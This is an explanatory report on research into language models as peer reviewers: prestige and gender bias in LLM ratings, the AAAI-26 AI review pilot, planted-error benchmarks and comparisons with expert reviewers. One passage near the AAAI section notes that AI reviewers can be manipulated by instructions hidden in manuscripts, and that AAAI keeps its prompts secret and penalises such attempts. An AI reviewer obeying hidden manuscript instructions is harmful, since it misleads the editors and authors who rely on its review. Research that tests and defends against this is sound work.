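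For the middle column, GPT-4o first read a well-known guide for referees by Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer, which says that most submitted papers are correct and that decisions often depend on importance. Reading the guide didn't make the scores for originality or significance any more informative, and the exposition score stopped predicting publication. Adding this one document lowered its odds ratio from 1.95 to 1.01 on the same papers, which suggests that these estimates are unstable.

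GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, produced a similar split. Its training data ended in September 2024, after some of the papers had come out, but the researchers had already excluded two papers whose outcomes it might have learned.

They also repeated the test on 41 accounting papers, five of which appeared in the top three accounting journals. The overall score and correctness again predicted publication. Originality had an odds ratio of about 2.5 but was not statistically significant. These results add little evidence because the analysis fitted seven variables to only five publications.

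### Does a model fail to see what matters?

With 18 publications, a null result is weak evidence. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if it was fairly strong, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 for originality or 2.0 for significance. The data are still compatible with an odds ratio of 1.4 for either, which would raise a 6.5% chance of publication to about 9%. That is nearly as strong as the relationship found for the overall score. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.3 reliably would take about 1,400 such papers.

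The split between the scores is also uncertain, because one score can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them is small. With GPT-5, the odds ratio was 1.97 for the correctness score and 1.48 for the significance score, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap is wider with GPT-4o, but only borderline statistically significant.

Selection makes importance harder to detect. Conference committees had already chosen these papers, and if they favoured important questions, the papers would differ less in importance than the full range of submissions an editor screens.

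The two-year deadline may favour correctness and exposition. Finance papers can take more than five years to get accepted, so those accepted quickly had probably been through at least one round of review before the conference. Such papers tend to be more polished and to address more objections, so GPT-4o's assessments may partly reflect how finished a paper was. Lu, Luo and Yu note that the short window weakens their estimates, but they don't consider whether it affects some dimensions more than others.

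Editors' choices also don't reliably measure importance. Leading journals rejected Akerlof's paper on "lemons", so a model that recognized its importance would have counted as wrong in a test like this one. Later citations, or experts' views after ten years, would be a better measure, though still imperfect.

Evidence from other fields suggests that models' scores for contribution carry some information. AIPR's novelty score predicted ICLR's decisions far better than guessing. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs score 1,000 articles from 100 economics journals with the authors' names removed. Scores for originality and impact were generally lower for articles from lower-ranked journals. The pattern was clearest with Google's Gemma 3, while Meta's LLaMA 3.3 gave nearly all papers similar marks for originality. The journals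 ranged from Econometrica to the Journal of Wine Economics, so their papers were much easier to tell apart than papers at a single top conference.

As with the predictions of impact factor, the models may have recognized a journal's style rather than a paper's quality. The same experiment included 120 fake papers written by AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated these about half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than articles from the 25 top-ranked journals. The estimate adjusts for length, but this is difficult because the fakes averaged 1,400 words and the full set of papers about 12,300. Even so, a high rating from this model does not prove that a paper makes a real contribution.

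The link between GPT-4o's correctness scores and publication doesn't show that the model found any errors. Those scores were moderately correlated with its exposition scores (0.41), and the researchers tested the two separately, so, as with AIPR, good writing may account for part of what looks like a judgment of method.

GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting and both models are now old, so the study provides little evidence about what the best current models can do with more time to reason. It does show that, among papers that had already impressed a committee, an older model's judgment of importance was not a useful guide to what editors would publish.

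The proposed division of labour can still be sensible, because a person can check a criticism of a regression against the paper more easily than a score of 6 for significance. Journals currently differ widely in their policies on AI. According to Lu, Luo and Yu, Contemporary Accounting Research bans reviewers from using generative AI, while Econometrica uses an AI tool to look for technical and expository problems in papers it has conditionally accepted.

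### The same economics papers under different names

The finance study controlled for authors' standing but left their names on the papers. In a second experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues changed the names and kept the text the same. They took 330 papers, three from each of 110 economics journals, and made 27 versions of each:

- One was anonymous.
- Ten carried the name of a prominent economist, five of them men and five women.
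- Ten carried a randomly generated name, again half male and half female.
- Six carried the name of an institution: MIT, Harvard, the London School of Economics (LSE), the University of Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore or Chulalongkorn University in Thailand.

Four models rated each of the 8,910 versions once, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), as if for a top-five economics journal. The table shows how the average rating changed from the anonymous version. An asterisk marks changes significant at the 5% level. The last row gives the effect of journal rank for comparison.

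| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent man | +0.39* | +0.03 | +0.40* | +0.23* |
| Prominent woman | +0.29* | −0.04 | +0.35* | +0.18* |
| Random male name | +0.09* | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10* | −0.08* | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22* | +0.12* | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Harvard | +0.24* | +0.08 | +0.12* | +0.18* |
| LSE | +0.15* | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07* |
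| Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07* |
| Chulalongkorn | +0.03 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.02 |
| Journal ranked 51–75 instead of 1–25 | −0.30* | −0.35* | −0.49* | −0.09 |

Three of the four models gave higher ratings to papers with a famous author's name. A prominent man's name raised GPT-4o mini's ratings by more than the difference between a top-25 journal and one ranked 51st to 75th. Famous names hardly changed the ratings from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, but it rated papers higher when the listed affiliation was MIT and lower when it was Chulalongkorn.

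A rise of 0.39 points is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of GPT-4o mini's ratings, which was 0.58. Suppose a journal used the model to screen anonymous papers and set a cut-off that rejected the lowest-rated quarter. If all the papers carried a prominent man's name instead, the same cut-off would reject only about 9% of them. This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that the name raises them all equally.

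The evidence of gender bias is weaker. The three models that favoured famous economists rated papers 0.05 to 0.10 points lower with a prominent woman's name than with a prominent man's, but the five men may be better known than the five women. Random names are a cleaner test because they carry no reputation, and with them the difference between men and women was at most 0.03 points for any model.

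### Newer tests of author bias

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to machine learning. They gave nine models 252 ICLR submissions, attributed in turn to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Most comparisons ended in a tie, but when the scores differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked group more often. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. On papers that ICLR had accepted, it gave the higher score to the version from the highly ranked university in 25% of comparisons and to the other version in 7%. Results for gender were mixed. Every model also tended to favour an author with 100 top-tier publications over one with none.

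The researchers argue that a model's final score can hide a stronger bias. A model assigns a probability to each possible score before it outputs one, and they used these probabilities to calculate an average score. With Ministral 8B, a small model, using averages instead of final scores raised the share of comparisons that favoured the highly ranked university from 4% to 69%. But averages rarely tie, so even a difference of 0.01 counts as a win, and the lower-ranked university's share rose by a similar factor, from 1.5% to 27%. The averages reveal many small differences that rounding had hidden, but they don't show that these differences are large enough to matter.

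Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o mini ten published articles, pairing each with 40 invented author names and four US universities, and repeated every combination 50 times. Attributing a paper to a less prestigious university lowered its quality score by about 1% when the model acted as an editor, and raised the rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2% when it acted as a reviewer. Overall effects of gender and race were at most 0.3%, although women fared somewhat worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities. The articles had all appeared in PNAS, a leading journal, so few were borderline cases, where a small penalty would change more decisions.

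More recent models show the bias too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, had five models rate 600 ICLR 2026 submissions on the conference's scale from 0 to 10. The prompt described the author either as less established or as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. The better reputation raised ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points with four of the models, including 0.5 points with Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception. The average effect is uncertain because the paper reports both 0.32 and 0.18 for what seems to be the same set-up. The description is also more explicit than a name on a title page, which may make the models more likely to use it.

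Not every model responds to authors' standing. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones. Pixtral's scores varied just as little, and the authors' identity didn't affect how many errors either model found. A journal therefore can't assume a result for one model holds for another.

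### How human reviewers compare

An author's name can strongly influence reviewers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huber and colleagues sent a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher to 3,300 potential reviewers. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

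This effect is far larger than the half-point rise in rejections that GPT-4o mini produced, but the two aren't directly comparable. The human reviewers read an unpublished manuscript under one of the most prestigious names possible, while GPT-4o mini read polished articles under invented names. To learn whether LLMs are more biased than people, researchers would need to give both the same papers under the same names.

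Ordinary conference decisions show smaller effects. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold. Among papers with equal scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in another. These gaps were not statistically significant under a stricter test, but a 2.8-point gap in 2026 was.

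ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers and area chairs, but many authors post their papers online before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for papers posted early and 0.2 points for the rest. This suggests that area chairs sometimes knew or guessed who the authors were. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, though, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for signs that area chairs set a higher bar for less prestigious institutions. If they did, accepted papers from those institutions should have been better than the others and later received more citations. They received fewer. The chairs may have used prestige as a partly accurate clue to quality, which blind review is supposed to prevent. But an institution's fame also attracts citations, so this test can't prove that the decisions were fair.

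Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in human ratings at ICLR 2026. Papers from more prestigious institutions received higher ratings even without an early preprint, which could reflect better work. Ratings rose slightly faster with prestige when a preprint had revealed the authors' names. This extra advantage was at most about 0.2 points between the most and least prestigious institutions, and was concentrated among borderline papers. The models' gap of 0.2 to 0.6 points looks larger, but their prompt stated the author's reputation, while many human reviewers may never have seen the preprint.

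*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found no substantial gender bias in human experts' scores of published papers. It inferred gender from first names, as most such studies do.

### What hiding names can and can't fix

The obvious remedy is to remove names, affiliations and acknowledgements before a model reads a paper, which costs almost nothing. Howell and colleagues expect this to be more reliable than telling the model to be fair, because earlier studies found that the improvements from such instructions are often superficial or unstable. Software can also apply it uniformly to every submission. But an editor who sees the names alongside the model's score can still favour a famous author.

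Models can sometimes work out who wrote a paper even after the names are removed. GPT-4o mini did so for six of the ten articles in Howell and colleagues' test, even though the published versions came out after its training ended. It had probably seen preprints or press coverage. The researchers got around this by altering the titles and abstracts, which a journal could hardly do to its submissions. Guo's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ICLR papers suggests that newer models may be better at identifying authors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models can identify authors from their writing, in a study that included research papers and peer reviews.

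Even a model that can't identify the authors may put some groups at a disadvantage. Awkward English can reveal that an author is not a native speaker, and an expensive dataset can reveal that the author works at a rich university. People respond to such clues too. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) cites evidence that ICLR reviewers are more critical of the writing of authors from countries where English is less widely spoken.

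Anonymity also does not help a paper whose subject the model undervalues. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4o mini favoured theoretical biology over clinical studies with patients, relative to the average research quality of the authors' departments. Howell and colleagues also cite evidence that LLMs penalize papers for disclosing their limitations.

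A journal can test for name bias by scoring the same papers with different names attached, and can repeat the test whenever it changes models. Biases about topic or style are harder to find, because changing a paper's subject also changes the research. To find them, the journal would have to compare the model's scores with the judgments of experts in each field, who may also be biased.

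## AAAI-26: an AI review for every paper

The models in the finance and economics studies had no effect on what happened to the papers they evaluated. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had an LLM review live submissions to its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. The system wrote one review, labelled as AI-generated, for each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for less than a dollar a paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who built the system, describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. They also report a survey in which authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones in most respects. The pilot shows that AI reviewing is cheap and practical on this scale, but does not show that it leads to better decisions.

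### A review without a score

AAAI-26 drew about 30,000 submissions, roughly twice as many as the year before. Verma puts the number of authors at 75,000 and notes that the committee tripled to 28,000 people.

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In Phase 1, at least two people review each paper, and a senior committee member, working under an area chair, recommends whether it should continue. AAAI rejects papers that fail at this point, so Phase 1 is a kind of late triage. The remaining papers get more reviewers, and their authors can reply to the reviews before the committee makes final decisions.

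The AI review supplemented the human reviews in Phase 1. When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it ruled out LLM scores, automated decisions and any replacement of human reviewers. Under AAAI's instructions, ordinary reviewers couldn't see the AI review until they had written their own. Senior committee members and area chairs could see it as soon as it was ready, and senior committee members were supposed to read it before making their Phase 1 recommendations.

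This kept the human reviews independent of the AI, but the AI reviews could still affect decisions. Even without a score, a review that describes a serious flaw can lead to a paper's rejection, especially when the human reviewers disagree.

Authors could reply to the AI review as they would to any other. According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the system did not revise its review in response, so the human reviewers had to judge whether a reply answered the criticism. An LLM also summarized the reviewers' discussions for senior members, but Biswas and colleagues evaluate only the AI reviews.

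### How the system wrote a review

The main model was GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning. It worked through each paper in several steps:

1. Software adjusts the images in the PDF to a standard resolution, and a text-recognition model converts the PDF into structured text. GPT-5 gets both versions, because in early tests it misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. GPT-5 examines the paper in five stages. "Story" covers the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports them. "Presentation" covers clarity, and "evaluations" covers datasets, comparisons and statistics. "Correctness" covers equations, proofs, algorithms and figures, and "significance" covers how the work compares with earlier research. Each stage builds on the results of the ones before it.
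3. During the evaluations and correctness stages, GPT-5 can run Python code, for instance to test a calculation. During the significance stage it can search the web.
4. GPT-5 combines its findings into a draft with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
5. It rereads the draft against the paper, looks for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and writes a final version.
6. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, checks the final review for problems such as offensive language, signs of bias or clues to the authors' identity. People inspect every review it flags.

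The developers ran the five stages on 30% of the papers first and inspected the output before processing the rest.

The system received only the anonymous PDF, which limits bias towards famous names. GPT-5 was instructed to search only published work from leading venues and to ignore preprints. This kept out unreviewed claims, but AI researchers often post their work as preprints first, so the system could have missed a paper's closest competitor.

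The last check could detect an insulting sentence but not a false statement about an equation, because o4-mini did not have the paper. It did help the developers find several submissions that revealed their authors' identities, and a few with possible ethical problems. AAAI had promised that human experts would review everything the LLM wrote. The developers inspected the flagged reviews, and AAAI relied on senior committee members to notice problems in the others.

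Invented references were very rare. The developers ran 100 reviews, containing 1,356 citations, through GPTZero's checking tool, which flagged ten of them. People looked these up and found one real mistake, a paper credited to the wrong venue. The test doesn't show whether the citations were relevant.

The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and under $23,000 in total, which OpenAI covered by donating credits for its models. A conference without a sponsor could probably afford this, though it would also need people to build and supervise the system. AAAI had said it would also estimate the environmental impact, but Biswas and colleagues give no figure.

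### What authors and committee members thought

Survey respondents rated their agreement with statements about a particular review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The table shows the AI reviews' five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

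| Criterion | Difference in favour of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Making technical errors in the review | −0.22 |
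| Overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected AI reviews to be useful in future.

Committee members thought the AI and human reviewers had different strengths. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed.

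Authors were almost evenly split on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews missed, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. This result is weaker than the +0.67 for technical errors. The AI may have found many faults that the human reviewers missed, but often not ones that the authors thought important.

The 320 usable written comments fit this reading. Respondents most often praised the AI for turning its criticisms into concrete advice for revision, and most often complained that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Lu, Luo and Yu reported the same weakness in GPT-4o's scores for finance papers. Other respondents complained about nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings. One author liked how the AI pinpointed technical ambiguities but thought it leaned towards exhaustive checklists and didn't say which problems mattered most.

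Newer models could make this worse if they list even more weaknesses, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Guo's test. AAAI could limit the length of reviews, but the model would then have to choose which weaknesses to keep, and respondents thought it was bad at setting priorities.

Only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. If the respondents were typical, 13.8% is still a large share for a conference with 22,977 papers under review.

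### Reasons for caution about the survey

The survey respondents may not have been representative. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews, so the survey covered at most 9% of the AI reviews AAAI sent out. Only 575 of those responses came from authors. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a voluntary survey, and 57.8% of respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful before the pilot began. The survey was at least anonymous and did not affect decisions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025), so authors had nothing to gain by flattering the conference.

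The differences in the table are also hard to interpret because Biswas and colleagues pooled responses from authors and committee members. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If they rated every review half a point higher than authors did, AI reviews would appear to lead by 0.18 points even with both kinds equally good. If they were harsher than authors, pooling would hide part of the AI reviews' lead. Separate results for the two groups are more reliable, and in these the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors.

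Authors had a particular reason to like the AI reviews, because the AI, unlike human reviewers, could not recommend rejecting their papers. Criticism is easier to appreciate without a verdict, and a fair test would have removed the scores from the human reviews too. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because authors found the AI reviews more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, and committee members, whose own papers were not at stake, also leaned towards the AI reviews.

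Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI. This could have biased their answers in either direction, since some people are impressed by AI and others object to it on principle. Blind comparisons, such as King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), avoid this problem.

Most importantly, the survey measured opinions about accuracy, and nobody checked a sample of the reviews to count how many of the reported errors were real. Authors know their own papers well enough that they can usually tell whether a criticism is right, but a committee member with a dozen papers to handle may believe a detailed, confident review without checking it.

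### Errors planted in published papers

Biswas and colleagues tested error detection directly with a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five stages. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, insert errors into the source files one at a time, such as a missing comparison or a misinterpreted result. This produced 783 altered papers. The AAAI-26 system reviewed each one, as did a baseline that used GPT-5 with a single prompt. Another LLM then judged whether each review identified the planted error and pointed to the altered text.

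The table shows the share of errors caught. The middle column shows the share caught by the one stage meant for that type of error, before the system wrote its final review.

| Type of error | Number planted | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
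| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system caught 500 of the errors, and the single prompt caught 336. This is a clearer gain than AIPR's pipeline achieved over a simple prompt in predicting ICLR's decisions. Reading a paper several times, with a different question each time, probably helps more with finding specific faults than with judging overall quality.

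Errors of significance were the hardest for the system to detect. The significance stage identified 82, but only 69 appeared in the final reviews. When GPT-5 selected which points to keep, it sometimes dropped the kind that respondents said was missing.

However, many of the planted errors were not worth catching. Two people independently inspected 35 of them and agreed that 22 were valid errors that a reviewer should report and that nine were too minor to mention. They disagreed on the other four. Six of the seven correctness errors were valid, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors were. Because the sample was so small, the true share of valid errors could be anywhere from about 46% to 77%.

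A sensible reviewer would therefore fail the part of this test where a nitpicking one would do well. The benchmark also counts only the planted errors a review catches, with no penalty for false alarms. A system that lists more complaints is more likely to catch a planted error, so some of the gain over the single prompt could come from longer reviews. To rule this out, the developers could give both systems the same limit on how many weaknesses they can list and count how many complaints were justified.

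The LLM judge seems to have been reliable, since two other people checked 40 of its verdicts and agreed that all but one were correct. The test shows that the AAAI-26 system is better than a simple prompt at finding planted errors. It doesn't show how either compares with a person, because no human reviewers took it.

*Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) also tests AI reviewers on errors planted in conference papers, in this case logical contradictions. Clanuwat's system also does well, which she attributes to both the choice of LLM and the design of the system around it. She also finds that AI reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation, for example through instructions hidden in a manuscript. AAAI had tested its system against known attacks and added safeguards, but it hasn't published the test results. Biswas and colleagues keep their exact prompts secret to make attacks harder, which also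 prevents outsiders from rebuilding the system.

### No control group for decisions

Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group, and nobody can tell whether the reviews changed which papers passed Phase 1 or improved the final decisions. The pilot didn't save reviewers any work, since AAAI kept all the human reviews and gave committee members an extra document to read.

AAAI could have learned much more with little extra effort by writing AI reviews for all the papers but showing senior members the reviews for only a random half of the papers before the Phase 1 decisions. With over 11,000 papers in each group, it could have detected a change of about two percentage points in the rejection rate. Finding out whether the changed decisions were better would take more work, such as having a second committee judge some of the papers in both groups.

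Two other conferences have since used random assignment to study reviewers who use LLMs themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) found that allowing limited use at ICML 2026 had almost no effect on decisions. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* compares reviewers who work unaided with two groups who use an LLM, one of which gets more guidance than the other. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. The participants are volunteers, though, and the experiment measures review quality more than decision quality.

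### What AAAI and EMNLP did next

AAAI continued the pilot for its 2027 conference, whose reviewing took place in the second half of 2026. In its call for papers, AAAI promises a system revised based on the first year's feedback. The AI review still has no rating, people still make all the decisions, and reviewers still see the AI review only after submitting their own.

The call describes the AI review as "non-decisional" and says its only formal role is to be visible to committee members during discussion. But it also says that senior members use "the reviews" to decide which papers pass Phase 1, and doesn't make clear whether they see the AI review before deciding. If they do, it can still influence triage. The call also lists hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI among the offences AAAI can punish, with penalties from desk rejection to a ban of several years.

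EMNLP, the language-processing conference, took a more cautious approach in 2026. Its *Call for Main Conference Papers* let authors opt in to AI reviews, which would play no part in decisions. The organizers promised to use either open-weight models on their own computers or commercial models whose providers agreed not to keep the data. Jessy Li, one of EMNLP's program chairs, had worked on the AAAI-26 pilot, and the EMNLP study came under the same ethics protocol.

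The AAAI-26 survey compared AI reviews with human ones, while the EMNLP study compares the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews by AI tools, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026). Keeping the reviews from the committee protects authors from the AI's mistakes, but it also prevents EMNLP from learning how AI reviews affect decisions. Authors who opt in are probably more favourable to AI than those who don't. The team does not appear to have published results yet.

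ACL Rolling Review, which provides human reviews for EMNLP and other language-processing conferences, is trying another use of AI. Its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a tool that checks a reviewer's draft for comments that are vague or break the guidelines, such as those dismissing a method as too simple. The tool doesn't have access to the paper or suggest criticisms of its own. In a first trial, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviews improved after editing, but the improvement was measured only by the tool itself.

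ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has a strong incentive to find something that works. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), it reports that submissions rose 62%, from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May, while the number of reviewers rose 23% and the number of qualified area chairs went from 1,415 to 1,424.

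## Three tests of AI reviews against experts and known flaws

The AAAI-26 survey recorded people's opinions of AI reviews. Three other studies from 2026 tested such reviews more strictly, and their results seem to conflict. In May, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers were less accurate than the best human reviewer of each paper, but more likely to raise important points. In October, King and Worthington reported that an AI's reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), also from October, found that LLMs disagreed widely about published articles and often missed flaws planted in them.

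### The rapidPeer comparison

rapidPeer is a service at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists choose a reviewer from another university, who doesn't learn the author's name. The service pays the reviewer well to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. It tells reviewers not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

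King and Worthington, who both work at the institute, used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews because ten papers had two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had only the paper and the instructions the human reviewers had followed. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

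OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair of human and AI reviews twice, once in each order, and a review won only if the model chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the model's choice changed with the order.

A Chinese news report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), gives results for seven areas of reviewing. The AI beat the experts in every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, in 99% of those on figures and tables, and in 92% of those on each of theory, framing and communication. Its average rating was 8.7 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for the experts.

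The experts did worst on figures (2.95 against Claude's 7.57) and sources (4.73 against 9.55). Many of them didn't mention the figures at all, which is a fault only if the figures needed comment. Much of Claude's lead on sources came from web search, since it won only 62% of those comparisons without web search.

### Would an AI judge prefer AI prose?

Claude and GPT-5.5 come from different companies, but LLMs can still prefer text that other LLMs wrote. King and Worthington ran several checks for this and other biases:

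- Style: Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews in an AI's style without changing their arguments. None of them won, and their average rating fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87.
- Length: in the 44 pairs of similar length, the AI review won every time.
- Choice of judge: Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons. AI reviews won more than 90% of the time, whichever model was the judge.
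- Missing context: GPT-5.5 had originally seen only the reviews. When it also had the manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, as Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports.
- Memory: Claude might have seen the published versions of older papers in its training data. Without web access, its reviews averaged 8.2 for papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for those from 2025–2026, so memory probably didn't help much.

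These checks make it unlikely that the AI won because of its tone or because it wrote more, but they can't rule out that LLMs tend to favor the same criticisms. If they do, GPT-5.5 would prefer the points Claude chose however they were worded, and using Claude as the judge wouldn't remove the bias. Heng Li (2026) makes a similar objection in *Is AI review better than human review?*, citing work by Baumann and colleagues on how alike AI systems think. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays another complaint, that an LLM had chosen the areas in which the reviews were compared.

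Human judges are the best answer to this worry. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, and one editor never chose the human review. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review practically every time, so its 87% agreement with the editors is just the 26 out of 30 again, though 新智元 finds it striking that the editors agreed with each other less often (80%).

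The editors didn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review was clear, specific and thorough, but had little way of knowing whether its criticisms were right. Erz also reports signs that the editors were not experts in the papers' subjects.

### Fewer false claims about the papers

King and Worthington therefore checked the reviews against the manuscripts. They split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into single claims about the paper, hid the source of each claim, and had an LLM look for evidence in the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example when a reviewer complained that robustness checks were missing but the paper had a section on them.

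| | Human reviews | Matched AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claim assessments | 956 | 1,039 |
| Wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The LLM checker seems to have been reliable. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and in the other three it had wrongly attributed an error to Claude. It also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers created by changing a few words. In the tuned reviews, none of the 651 references with a standard identifier turned out to be invented.

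This is stronger evidence than the preferences because the answers can be checked against the manuscript. But it mainly measures misreading. A reviewer can describe an experiment correctly and still be wrong to call it flawed, and the manuscript usually isn't enough to determine whether the criticism is right.

King and Worthington say they did not measure how much the reviews improved the papers, or what would happen to research as a whole if journals switched to AI reviewing. They also want more evidence before applying the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, though a finding that AI beats its reviewers is unlikely to promote the service. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do the part of reviewing that helps authors, but would leave publication decisions to an accountable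 editor.

Two smaller comparisons that King and Worthington cite had opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

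### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

Kim and colleagues used judges who knew the subject and had access to the paper. The team chose 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from Nature and its sister journals, including 73 from Nature Communications. The journals had published the reviewers' reports, and the authors had posted the pre-review versions, so the team could compare AI and human reviewers on the same text.

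The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all now about a year old. Each could open the paper's supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's own sites, and could make at most five criticisms. The researchers also split the human reviews into separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms, answering up to three questions about each:

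1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, how significant is it, from 0 (better left out) to 2 (fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper)?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers of each paper. A criticism got full marks if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

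| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more important. GPT-5.2's lead in full marks over the best human was statistically significant, while the other two models' leads could easily be due to chance. When the scientists judged whole reviews instead of single criticisms, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human 49% of the time.

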